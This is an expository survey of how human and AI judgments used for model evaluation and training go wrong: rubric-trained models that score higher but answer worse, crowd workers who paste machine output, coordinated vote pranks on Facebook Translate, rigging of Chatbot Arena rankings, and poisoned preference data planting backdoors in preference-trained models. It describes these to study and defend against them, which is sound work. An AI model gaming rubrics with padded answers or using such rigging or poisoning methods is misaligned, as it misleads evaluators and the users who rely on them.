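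*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in a small medical model. Training on rubrics raised the model's score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. Physicians had also written criteria to test whether an answer got the main decision right, and the model's score on those fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the lost score, so length alone was not the cause. In a separate test on the original model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

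The damage depended on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge nearly always preferred the trained model and another usually preferred the original, so AI judges are an uncertain standard too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria and giving points for a group only if an answer meets all of them. In the example of the sick baby, the groups might be urgency (four criteria), home care (three) and follow-up (three). The answer that omits urgent care now loses all four urgency points and scores 6. The other answer, if it meets every criterion for urgency and home care, still scores 7, which is now the higher score. The full method, which also names mistakes that cancel a group's points, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the checklist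 score to 35.0. The original model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the method recovered only part of the loss.

Grouping criteria also has a drawback. Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges' most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement. Separate criteria are easier to check, but a model can make up for missing an important one by meeting several trivial ones. Grouping criteria prevents this only if the judge checks every part.

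Other researchers have tried changing how training uses the rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality decline as the total rubric score rises, so they compare answers on each aspect separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and describes another method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. As a simpler check, developers who use human raters could have a second group compare a sample of the answers without the rubric. If that group regularly prefers answers with lower rubric scores, the rubric probably omits something important or gives it too few points.

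## Detecting careless work and machine-written answers

Clear guidelines don't help when a contributor skips the task. In paid translation, contributors usually skip it by pasting the source text into a translation program and submitting the result. *Using Mechanical Turk to Build Machine Translation Evaluation Sets* (Bloodgood and Callison-Burch, 2014; first appeared in 2010) reports that many workers did this in an early collection of Urdu translations, although the instructions forbade it. The researchers checked for pasted translations by hand, rejected them, and blocked the workers who had sent them.

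Checking by hand seems to have been good enough for a rough comparison of translation systems, which was the purpose of the collection. When scored against four professional translations, the second and third of three systems did 99.0% and 80.5% as well as the first. When scored against the workers' translations, they did 100.9% and 80.4% as well.

In their second round, Zaidan and Callison-Burch made pasting harder by showing workers the Urdu sentences as images. They also gave workers ten sentences at a time instead of a whole document. They report significant improvements over the first round, but give no separate score for each round. The images probably account for most of the improvement, but we can't tell from this project how much. Images are a much weaker obstacle today, because phones and language models can read the text in them.

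### What each kind of check catches

In an entrance test, applicants do some sample work before they join. This keeps out unskilled people who take the test themselves. But on an anonymous marketplace, an applicant can get somebody else to take it, and a person who passes can stop trying the next day. Yvette Graham and colleagues, who published a widely used check for translation ratings in 2017, left out entrance tests for both reasons.

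Gold items test workers throughout the job. If a rater has to get at least eight of ten two-way comparisons right, someone who clicks at random passes 5% of the time, but a rater who is right 75% of the time passes only 53% of the time. A short test with a strict pass mark therefore rejects many useful raters. Gold items also cost money because an expert has to prepare the answers, and workers can share those answers if the same items keep coming back.

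Automatic filters are cheaper and can reject an English translation that is empty, still in Urdu, or a third as long as its source. The Urdu project used such measurements to score translations, with separate penalties for being too short and too long. These filters miss bad translations that look like ordinary English. Professionals translated one headline as "Barack Obama: America Will Adopt a New Iran Strategy". A worker's sarcastic version had Obama and America weaving "new evil strategies against Iran", and no filter for language or length would have caught it. Machine translations usually pass these filters too.

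Comparing translations with one another can even favour machine output. Zaidan and Callison-Burch scored a translation higher if it resembled the others of the same sentence, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. But if two of four workers paste the sentence into the same translation program, their identical answers look like a consensus. An organiser can guard against this by running the source through the popular programs and looking for close matches, although an honest translation of a short sentence will sometimes match too.

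Repeated items catch workers who click at random, but they don't catch a worker who gives everything 70 points, because those scores are consistent. Catching that worker requires two items that deserve different scores, and the easiest way to create such a pair is to damage a copy of a translation on purpose.

### Scoring a damaged copy

Graham and colleagues built their method around such pairs. It works as follows:

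1. A worker takes a batch of 100 translations and scores them one at a time on a slider from 0 to 100, with no way to go back. When the question is about meaning, the screen also shows a professional translation for comparison. When it is about fluency, the worker sees only the text to be scored. Neither question requires the source language.
2. Seventy of the translations are ordinary machine output. The other thirty are damaged copies of ten of these, exact repeats of ten more, and professional translations of the sentences behind another ten.
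3. At least forty other translations come between the two members of a pair, so the worker is unlikely to remember the first score.
4. The researchers subtract the damaged copy's score from the original's, and one score from the other for each repeated translation.
5. They keep the worker's judgments only if the drops for damaged copies are reliably larger than the differences between repeats.

The type of damage depends on whether the question is about meaning or fluency. For meaning, a program deletes a run of words, taking more from longer sentences. It deletes four words from a nine-word sentence, so "the minister stepped down on Monday after the vote" might become "the minister after the vote". For fluency, the program repeats two words in the wrong place, as in "the minister stepped down on Monday minister stepped after the vote".

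Step 5 uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. One batch gives the researchers ten drops and ten differences between repeats. The test ranks all twenty from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the ten drops. Random clicking gives a sum of about 105. If every drop is larger than every difference between repeats, the sum is 155. A worker passes with a sum of 128 or more, which would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. Because the test uses ranks, it doesn't penalise someone who keeps the slider between 40 and 60.

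The researchers tried the method on Mechanical Turk with systems from the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual contest whose successor is the Conference on Machine Translation. Many workers failed:

| Direction and question | Workers | Workers who passed | Batches submitted | Batches paid for | Batches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, meaning | 319 | 94 (29%) | 543 | 410 | 192 |
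| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 53 (52%) | 288 | 260 | 152 |
| English to Spanish, meaning | 45 | 21 (47%) | 278 | 245 | 204 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 21 (57%) | 336 | 250 | 211 |

The test with damaged copies identified nearly all of the workers who were removed. A further test, for inconsistent scores on repeated translations, removed only two more. The professional translations were also a useful check. When one came up in the meaning task, the worker saw the same text twice, once as the standard and once as the text to score. The researchers thought this too obvious to be a good test, but many workers gave the identical text a low score.

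Graham and colleagues refused payment only when they were sure that a worker had been extremely careless or had used a program. They therefore paid for 218 batches of Spanish-to-English meaning judgments that they didn't use. Even so, each question cost only about $40 per translation system and direction, partly because pay was low. A batch of meaning judgments paid $0.90, or about $1.27 an hour at the average speed of the Spanish-to-English workers who passed. A pilot that offered $1 or more per batch attracted many more workers whose judgments were unusable. Better pay may therefore need to come with a way to direct the work to people who have already done it well.

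The new rankings were similar to the official ones from 2012, but with equal numbers of judgments, the new method found about three and a half times as many statistically significant differences between Spanish-to-English systems and almost four times as many between English-to-Spanish systems. It also found one clear winner in each direction, which the official judgments had not. The new method also had judges score translations one by one, while the 2012 judges had ranked several side by side. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but it can't show how much screening with damaged copies contributed.

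### Careful raters who fail

A worker can fail this test without being careless. For example, a worker whose scores for the same translation typically differ by 15 points might mark damaged copies down by 15 points on average. This worker clearly notices the damage, but with only ten pairs of each kind, the test would fail them about one time in three. After four batches, it would almost never fail them. Newcomers and people who do only one batch are therefore most at risk.

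Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, found the same weakness in real data. Baldwin had helped develop the original method. The team correlated each worker's scores at the 2016 conference with the average scores of approved workers. Few inaccurate workers had passed, but about a third of those with a correlation above 0.6 had failed. On the Turkish-to-English task, two thirds of the 256 workers failed, and the test separated good workers from bad ones poorly. The share of good workers rejected is uncertain because approved workers also supplied the standard.

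Mathur and colleagues kept every worker but estimated how harsh and how precise each one was, and gave precise workers more weight. With five workers per translation, the resulting scores correlated at 0.72 with the standard, compared with 0.65 for a plain average of adjusted scores. But the model's estimates were badly wrong for a worker who had given one batch all zeros and most of another batch 100s. A simple rule against giving a whole batch the same score would have caught that worker, so it makes sense to remove the obvious cases first and then weight everyone else.

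Pass rates have stayed low. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation, only 46% of crowd workers' judgments (224,046 of 487,674) came from workers who passed. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) compared reading translations with listening to them. About a fifth of the items were checks, and only 42 of 225 workers passed in the text version and 48 of 242 in the audio version. In the text version, about 4,600 of 23,300 judgments came from workers who passed, and a fifth of those were for check items, so the researchers collected roughly six judgments for each usable one.

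Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for impossibly quick work, sliders that never moved and identical scores throughout. They were much stricter about payment than the 2017 study, approving only 47 workers in the text version. This saves money, but refusing to pay anyone who fails a statistical test will sometimes punish honest work. Passing doesn't prove much skill, either. The workers who passed ranked a professional human translation below every machine system, so their scores on the damaged copies had shown only that they noticed large faults.

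### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI relied much more on an entrance test when it hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022. It recruited them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Applicants marked which texts were sensitive and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own. Applicants also answered delicate requests, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. As a rough guide, OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on both the labels and the rankings, and a score of 6 for the written answers. It also asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

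This test covered skills that a damaged copy can't measure, such as tact. It also selected people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. That suits a company that wants raters to apply its own standard, but it makes them less representative of users. The chosen raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77% of the time. The screening evidently wasn't needed for that level of agreement, although OpenAI had other reasons for it.

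### Raters who use language models

Chatbots let crowd workers generate answers to almost any written task, not only translations. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They estimate that workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. The lower figure counts only summaries that a detection program scored as at least 98% likely to be machine-written, and the higher figure counts all those scored above 50%.

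The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The program classified all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classified 10 as machine-written. This supports the estimate, although 46 summaries are a small sample. The researchers had to train the program on the same task because ready-made detectors did badly. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

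In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested the image trick again on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers. They first estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model when nobody mentioned the subject. They then divided 720 workers into nine groups with different instructions and obstacles. The table gives the estimated share of machine-written summaries in each group.

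| Instructions | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request to write the summary unaided | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each group had about 80 people, so most of these figures could be off by five or six points, but the pattern is still fairly clear. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the use of language models by almost half, though no measure eliminated it. The indirect request had very little effect by itself.

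Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is unreliable. Of 31 workers who showed telltale signs, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it. Obstacles to using a model, such as disabling copying, can also remove evidence of it. In the first group of 168 workers, the detector classified 55% of summaries as machine-written if the worker had copied text, and 9% if not. Even with copying disabled, a determined worker can still retype the chatbot's answer.

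Machine-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for human-written ones, but they were much more alike. That similarity may be acceptable to someone who only wants good summaries. It is a problem for a developer who wants to learn what different people think and is unknowingly paying them for a model's output.

These experiments involved writing, and the results may not carry over to preference comparisons. A lazy rater can choose between two answers with one click, which is quicker than asking a chatbot. Raters are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when they also have to write a justification or compare two long legal memoranda. If they submit only a click, a detector has no text to examine.

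News reports suggest that the problem has reached better-paid work. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported that Scale AI had struggled with spam from unqualified contributors in 2023 and 2024, while it was helping to train Google's Gemini. The spam included gibberish and explanations written by chatbots. Scale disputed the story and said it removed spam before customers received the data. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Dismissals don't show how common the practice is, because they include only the people who were caught.

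### When a model can pass the test

Gold items caught careless raters because carelessness led to wrong answers, but they can miss a rater who copies correct answers from a good model. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. Models have improved a great deal since then.

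In the earlier example, an honest rater who was right 75% of the time had a 53% chance of getting at least eight of ten gold items right. Someone who copies from a model that is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance. The test therefore removes about half of such honest raters and almost none of the copiers. Repeated items have the same problem, since Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT also agreed with itself more often than crowd workers or trained annotators agreed with one another. A current model would also detect a damaged translation with four missing words.

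Gold items that current models get wrong could help an organiser detect machine-written answers, but people often find those items hard too, and the next model may answer them correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes measuring what a worker contributes beyond the model's answer. This method needs no gold items, only the model's answers and those of other workers.

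Suppose a model and two honest raters each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Among the comparisons where the model picked A, the two raters agree with each other 68% of the time. A third person who always copies the model also agrees with each honest rater 68% of the time, so raw agreement can't expose the copier. But each honest rater picks A in 68% of these comparisons and B in the rest, so the two would agree only 56% of the time if their choices were unrelated. Their extra agreement comes from noticing the same mistakes by the model. The copier's choices add no information, because anyone who picked A every time would agree with an honest rater on 68% of these comparisons without reading the answers.

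In tests on real datasets, the method detected low-effort cheating. It still has trouble distinguishing people who copy a model's answers from those who use the model sensibly, for instance to check a fact before making up their own minds. It could also miss a group of workers who all copy from a model the organiser hasn't thought of, because their matching answers would look like independent human insight.

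### Checking ordinary users

Companies that collect preferences from users have even fewer ways to detect careless answers. They can't insert gold items, because users ask their own questions, and they can't make anyone judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with models of unequal quality, such as an old and a new version. This resembles the damaged copy, except that the better model doesn't always give the better answer. An attentive user should choose the better model's answers more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model's answers half the time.

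They describe each user by an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If people who read carefully prefer the stronger model's answer in a share μ of cases, the user chooses it with probability

P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ = 0.74, users choose the stronger model 74% of the time if they are fully attentive (η = 1), 62% if η = 0.5, and 50% if η = 0. A procedure like Dawid and Skene's first estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then how attentive each user probably is.

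This takes many comparisons from each user. If the company keeps users who choose the stronger model at least 31 times out of 50, it keeps 6% of random clickers and loses about 2% of fully attentive users. With ten comparisons and a cut-off of seven, it keeps 17% of random clickers and loses 25% of attentive users. Many people who see a comparison only occasionally will never make enough of them.

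Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and inattentive ones were random. They trained a language model on the comparisons of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four settings, its win rate against the untrained model was one to six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's comparisons. The simulated users fit the formula's assumptions exactly, so real users would probably be harder to sort.

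Attentive users stand out from random clickers when one of the two models is far better than the other, but the comparisons are then less useful for training because the losing answers are so poor. When the models are equally good, attentive users are indistinguishable from random clickers, and filtering in that case did not raise the win rate.

The company also has to know μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or mostly inattentive if μ is 1. Cai and Li propose estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. They mostly assume that μ is the same for every user, but it probably varies. Someone who asks only for simple recipes may get equally good answers from both models and choose each one half the time. Another user may prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. The formula would count both users as inattentive, and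 the company would discard their feedback.

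## Coordinated manipulation of votes and ratings

Some contributors read the task carefully and then deliberately give wrong answers, and they can do much more damage as a group. In July 2010, members of the Turkish discussion forum Inci Sözlük proposed obscene wordings in Facebook's translation tool and voted for them together. Turkish users who messaged someone who was offline then read that their message had failed "because of your tiny penis", and the word for "Like" became an obscenity. The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* reports that the new wordings apparently went live without any human check. Facebook rolled them back on Wednesday 28 July. It also temporarily switched off the translation tool for several languages, as Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010) reports, so honest volunteers could not work either.

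The rollback didn't prevent further pranks. Gawker's *Did Facebook Just Get Hacked?* reports that the word "inci" appeared throughout the Latin American Spanish interface later that year. In January 2011 the French menu for reporting a user had an added reason, that "the little brother of Dylan Zéroosiix" had insulted the person in a chat. The Register's *Facebook system messages subverted by French pranksters* (2011) attributes this to votes as well.

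### Why the vote was easy to capture

Facebook's software automatically published the translations that won the most votes. Cluley explains in *Happy bitchday from Facebook* that a wrong translation could replace the correct one if enough people voted for it. Professionals had checked the French and Spanish translations before Facebook released them, but the tool stayed open afterwards so that users could correct mistakes, and changes that won the vote apparently skipped the professional check.

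The press reports don't give the number of votes needed to change a translation, but members of one forum could evidently cast enough. Since a handful of people did most of the translating in each language, there may have been few honest votes to outnumber. If 15 regulars had approved a translation, 40 visitors could easily outvote them. Those 40 votes would have been very weak evidence of quality, because people who follow the same forum post are all repeating one opinion.

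The pranksters chose text that almost everyone saw, which made the joke worthwhile. The result could have been worse, since criminals might have replaced popular words with disguised web addresses, as Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro pointed out.

### When colluders look like the best raters

The checks for careless work would not have stopped the forum's members. They knew Turkish, so they could have passed an entrance test, answered gold items correctly and noticed a damaged translation. A person who votes honestly on 980 strings and dishonestly on 20 looks careful by all of these measures.

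Methods that reward agreement can even give such a group extra influence. Suppose seven people vote on 1,000 pairs of translations, and each is right 80% of the time. Four vote independently, and the other three all vote the way one of them decides. Because those three vote as a block, they are on the winning side 92% of the time, compared with 76% for each independent voter.

The three then all vote for an obscene translation, and the other four vote against it, so an ordinary majority rejects it by 4 to 3. But if the organiser treats those past records as accuracy and combines the votes by Dawid and Skene's rule, each colluder's vote multiplies the odds on the option it supports by 11, and each honest vote by only 3.2. The combined odds favour the obscene translation by about 12 to 1. If the organiser then recalculates the weights, the colluders' record rises to 100%, because they now decide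 every pair, and the honest voters' record falls to 68%.

Weights based on gold items would avoid this fault, because all seven would score about 80% and the honest majority would win. But these weights would not help if the colluders outnumbered everyone else. Facebook's patent application describes a rule that bases a voter's weight on the popularity of the voter's own translations. This rule would be easier to exploit, because members of a group can vote for one another's translations.

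### Defences and their costs

A project can hold changes to prominent text until a person approves them. Ferguson recommended checking all user contributions before publication, but reviewing thousands of strings would recreate the bottleneck, and some languages have no qualified reviewer. Far fewer strings may need this protection. In 2012 Rising Voices republished an article about volunteers who were translating Facebook into languages it didn't offer. The organiser had picked out about 200 of the most common messages, which could take as little as a couple of hours to translate. Checking later changes to 200 such strings would take little work and would probably have stopped the change to "Like", though perhaps not the one to the French reporting menu, which people seldom open.

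Another option is to require more votes for more visible strings. If a rare error message needs 10 votes and "Like" needs 500, 40 pranksters can only vandalise text that few people see. But this rule would also block small communities such as the Polish translators' group, whose 71 members could not have improved "Like" by themselves. Setting the threshold as a share of a language's active voters would be fairer, but it would leave small languages easier to attack.

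Facebook could also have ignored votes from new accounts or from people without a record of accepted translations. This would have stopped a group from opening fifty accounts in an afternoon and voting with them. It would have done much less against forum members who already used the site, and a patient group could have built up a good record before attacking. It would also have made honest newcomers wait before their votes counted.

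Software can look for people who vote alike suspiciously often. In the example, two honest voters choose the same translation 68% of the time, while two colluders always do, which is obvious after 1,000 pairs. But if the colluders vote together on only 20 of those pairs and independently on the rest, they agree on 68.6%, which is too close to the honest rate to tell them apart. A sudden run of votes for one unusual wording would be a better clue, but honest campaigns produce the same pattern. The Polish volunteers who called on one another to vote down a faulty string would have been flagged too, so somebody should read the translation before penalising the voters.

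Rollback limits the damage when other defences fail. Storing the old translations takes little space, but someone has to notice the bad one, and users see it until then. A group can also vote the bad translation back in after the old one is restored. Locking the restored string for a few weeks prevents that, but also delays real corrections to it.

The most drastic response is to stop accepting contributions. According to the article on Rising Voices, neither Facebook nor Google had added languages to their translation systems for quite a while, and its author had heard second-hand that Facebook had trouble with spam and poor quality from some smaller teams. If that was the reason, speakers of languages still waiting to join were kept out because of problems they had not caused.

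### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Forty votes from one forum would count for less if a change also needed support from people who normally vote differently. The social network X has such a rule for Community Notes, which users write and rate to add context to posts. A note appears publicly only if raters from opposing camps find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls this the central principle of the design, meant to keep any one ideological group from taking over.

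*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that the simplest form of the rule scores an item by its lowest approval rate in any group. A note approved by 95% of one group and 20% of another scores 20, so it ranks below a note approved by 60% and 55%, which scores 55.

Community Notes doesn't ask raters which camp they belong to, but infers it from their ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives the core of the model, in which rater i's rating of note j is

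r = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_i δ_j + error

Here μ is the average rating, α_i is the rater's generosity, β_j is the note's quality, γ_i is the rater's position between the two camps, and δ_j is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The software fits these values to match all the ratings as closely as possible, and a note needs a high β_j to appear in public.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, and two equally generous raters have γ = 1 and γ = −1. If both give a note the top rating of 1, the model fits β = 0.5 and δ = 0, so the note gets full credit for quality. If the first rater gives it 1 and the second gives it 0, the model fits β = 0 and δ = 0.5, so the note gets no credit for quality because the difference is attributed to the raters' camps.

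Suppose a hundred people at γ = 1 give the note top ratings and nobody from the other side rates it. Either quality or a shared viewpoint could explain these ratings. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and if it penalises β and δ equally, it attributes the ratings equally to both explanations and sets β and δ to about 0.25 each. Another thousand ratings from the same side would hardly change these values.

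The penalties also hold back notes with few ratings, much as Raj's method pulls uncertain raters towards the average. This makes it harder to push a note through with a few coordinated ratings, but it also delays good notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes and found that 33.7% had ratings good enough for publication but too few of them. Of those old enough to have a complete record, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. A rule that waits for more ratings will therefore often mean that a good note is never published.

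Community Notes places raters on a single scale, so it may not recognise a group that forms for a reason unrelated to that scale. People who share a joke on a Turkish forum may have different politics, so their joint vote could count as broad agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions two other safeguards that X has added: software that detects cliques of accounts that rate together, and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings.

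X also judges raters by how well they agree with the final decision on a note. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may reward conformity and reduce coverage of controversial topics. It instead proposes judging raters by how stable their ratings are. That would be fairer to consistent dissenters, but a disciplined group of colluders can also rate consistently.

The rule would suit a translation project only where volunteers have lasting disagreements, as the Irish volunteers did over whether to translate "mobile phone" as "fón" or "guthán". A wording that pleased both sides would have been a good choice. Most strings don't divide volunteers in this way, so the software would have little to learn from.

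### Rigged votes in public model rankings

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, which makes it harder to favour a particular model. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. A high rank is valuable advertising, and people bet on the ranking.

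Hiding models' names from voters isn't sufficient protection by itself. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes software trained to recognise a chosen model from its answers, with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The paper then simulates adding false votes to the real ones on Chatbot Arena. Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, and lifting the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381.

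But each model comes up rarely, so an attacker would have had to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that attackers don't have to wait for their model to appear. The site calculates all scores together, so a vote against a close rival can help even when the favoured model is not in the comparison. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of false votes were enough to improve a model's rank. When attackers knew the models' names and cast 20,000 false votes, the average gain was about ten places, compared with four when they voted only on their own model. In a more realistic test with 25 models and hidden names, the average gain was three to five places.

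Both teams tested defences. Requiring a login and limiting each account's activity makes an attack harder. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the 206,000 comparisons would take 2,060 accounts. But people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, and a strict limit also turns away its most active honest users.

The site can also look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Attackers can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their model isn't involved. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests publishing slightly altered scores, so that people who imitate the ranking also copy its errors and can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

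Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept choosing the same option removed 80% of the gain from the crudest kind of rigging. A test for unusual voting patterns also worked at first, but its detection rate fell to 20% when the attackers mixed in some ordinary votes. Their third defence discarded votes that contradicted a model's record. At its strictest, it threw out any win that had less than a 30% chance according to the models' scores, and attackers still gained six or seven places. This filter would also badly distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, discarding every upset makes it look unbeatable and hides any improvement in the weaker model.

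Close rankings are fragile even without an attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, and both votes were surprising losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%.

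Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions explain the difference. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and sensitivity depends on how close the leading scores are. The same search found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games would change the top team in the NBA, and basketball results don't depend on careless voters. So the two votes mainly show that first and second place were almost tied, not that an attacker could change the result with two votes, because the researchers could search the complete data for the most influential ones.

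All these attacks were simulated on copies of past votes. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, which is some reassurance, but a successful attack might go unnoticed. The simulations can't show how many false votes would get past the live site's combined defences or how quickly its staff would react.

### False preferences in training data

False preferences can also affect models trained on them. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, adding false comparisons equal to 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden harmful behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a model trained by direct preference optimisation. In the other, reversing the preferred answer in 0.3% of comparisons was enough to manipulate a model, and conventional defences didn't prevent it.

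These shares are small, since 0.3% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons is only 300. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had divided the comparisons equally, each would have supplied about 2.5%, so a single dishonest rater could have exceeded both shares. But the second experiment used calculations to select which comparisons to reverse. A rater sees only their own queue and usually can't know which comparisons in it matter most.

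The number of comparisons an attacker must add or change depends heavily on what the attacker can do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. It also cites a method that steers a model towards a target by reversing a small, carefully chosen set of existing comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that attacks are made harder because a preference, which is only a choice between two answers, affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does.

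Developers who employ raters have an advantage over Facebook because they can decide who judges what, whereas the forum's members could all choose to vote on the string for "Like". If 5% of raters collude and the developer randomly assigns three people to each comparison, only 0.7% of comparisons will have two or more colluders. A lone colluder can change the majority only if an honest rater makes the same choice by mistake. This protection requires three judgments per comparison instead of one, and it isn't available for feedback from ordinary users, who choose what to ask and can coordinate their choices.

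Researchers have proposed several other defences. *SAFER* mentions methods that use simple rules or several models to filter out suspicious comparisons. Its own method examines a reward model's internal features to find the comparisons that influence the model most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* changes the training method so that a limited number of reversed preferences does less harm. Filtering, like other screening, may also remove the judgments of honest raters with unusual opinions.

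No public research has tested whether 0.3% or 0.5% would be enough to affect a large commercial model. Such a model learns from several kinds of data, and its developer may screen raters, repeat judgments and test the model before release. Any of these steps might stop an attack, but a small group might know how to avoid them all. A developer could find out by having a few trusted raters submit false preferences to a separate copy of the dataset, without telling the people who check the data, and then training a test model on what gets through.

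## How crowd judgments compare with those of professionals

Honest, attentive raters can still miss mistakes that a translator would notice. For example, the workers who passed Ul Haq and colleagues' screening ranked a professional translation below the output of every machine system. Most of the evidence on how crowds compare with professionals comes from WMT, the annual machine translation contest.

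### How well WMT's own judges agreed

For years, most of WMT's judges were researchers who had entered systems in the contest. They ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, and the organisers converted each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. The table gives the judges' agreement as kappa.

| Year | Different judges | Same judge, repeated item |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
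| 2013 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

A verdict could be "better", "worse" or "equal". If all three were equally common, a kappa of 0.26 would mean that two judges agreed 51% of the time. A kappa of 0.41 would mean that a judge who saw the same pair again repeated the first verdict only 61% of the time. Paid crowd workers supplied some of the judgments in 2012 and 2013. The organisers went back to researchers in 2014 because agreement was worryingly low for some languages. But agreement in 2014 was still lower than in 2011, so crowd workers were not the only cause of the low agreement.

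Judges who often disagree can still produce a useful ranking. Suppose system A has the better translation 60% of the time, and the judges reverse a quarter of their verdicts at random. A still wins 55% of the comparisons, and over a thousand comparisons that lead is unlikely to be luck. More comparisons don't remove a bias the judges share, such as the slight preference WMT's researchers showed for their own systems' translations even when the names were hidden.

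The meaning of "expert" varies between studies. Callison-Burch found in 2009 that combined crowd judgments agreed well with those of experts, but these experts were people who develop translation systems. In later studies, such people are classed as non-experts, and "expert" means a professional translator.

### The case for crowds

Crowd workers screened with damaged copies largely reproduced WMT's 2012 rankings, though they contradicted one official result for Spanish to English and did not confirm three for English to Spanish. About 300 judgments of meaning per system were enough to separate the better systems from the middling and weak ones.

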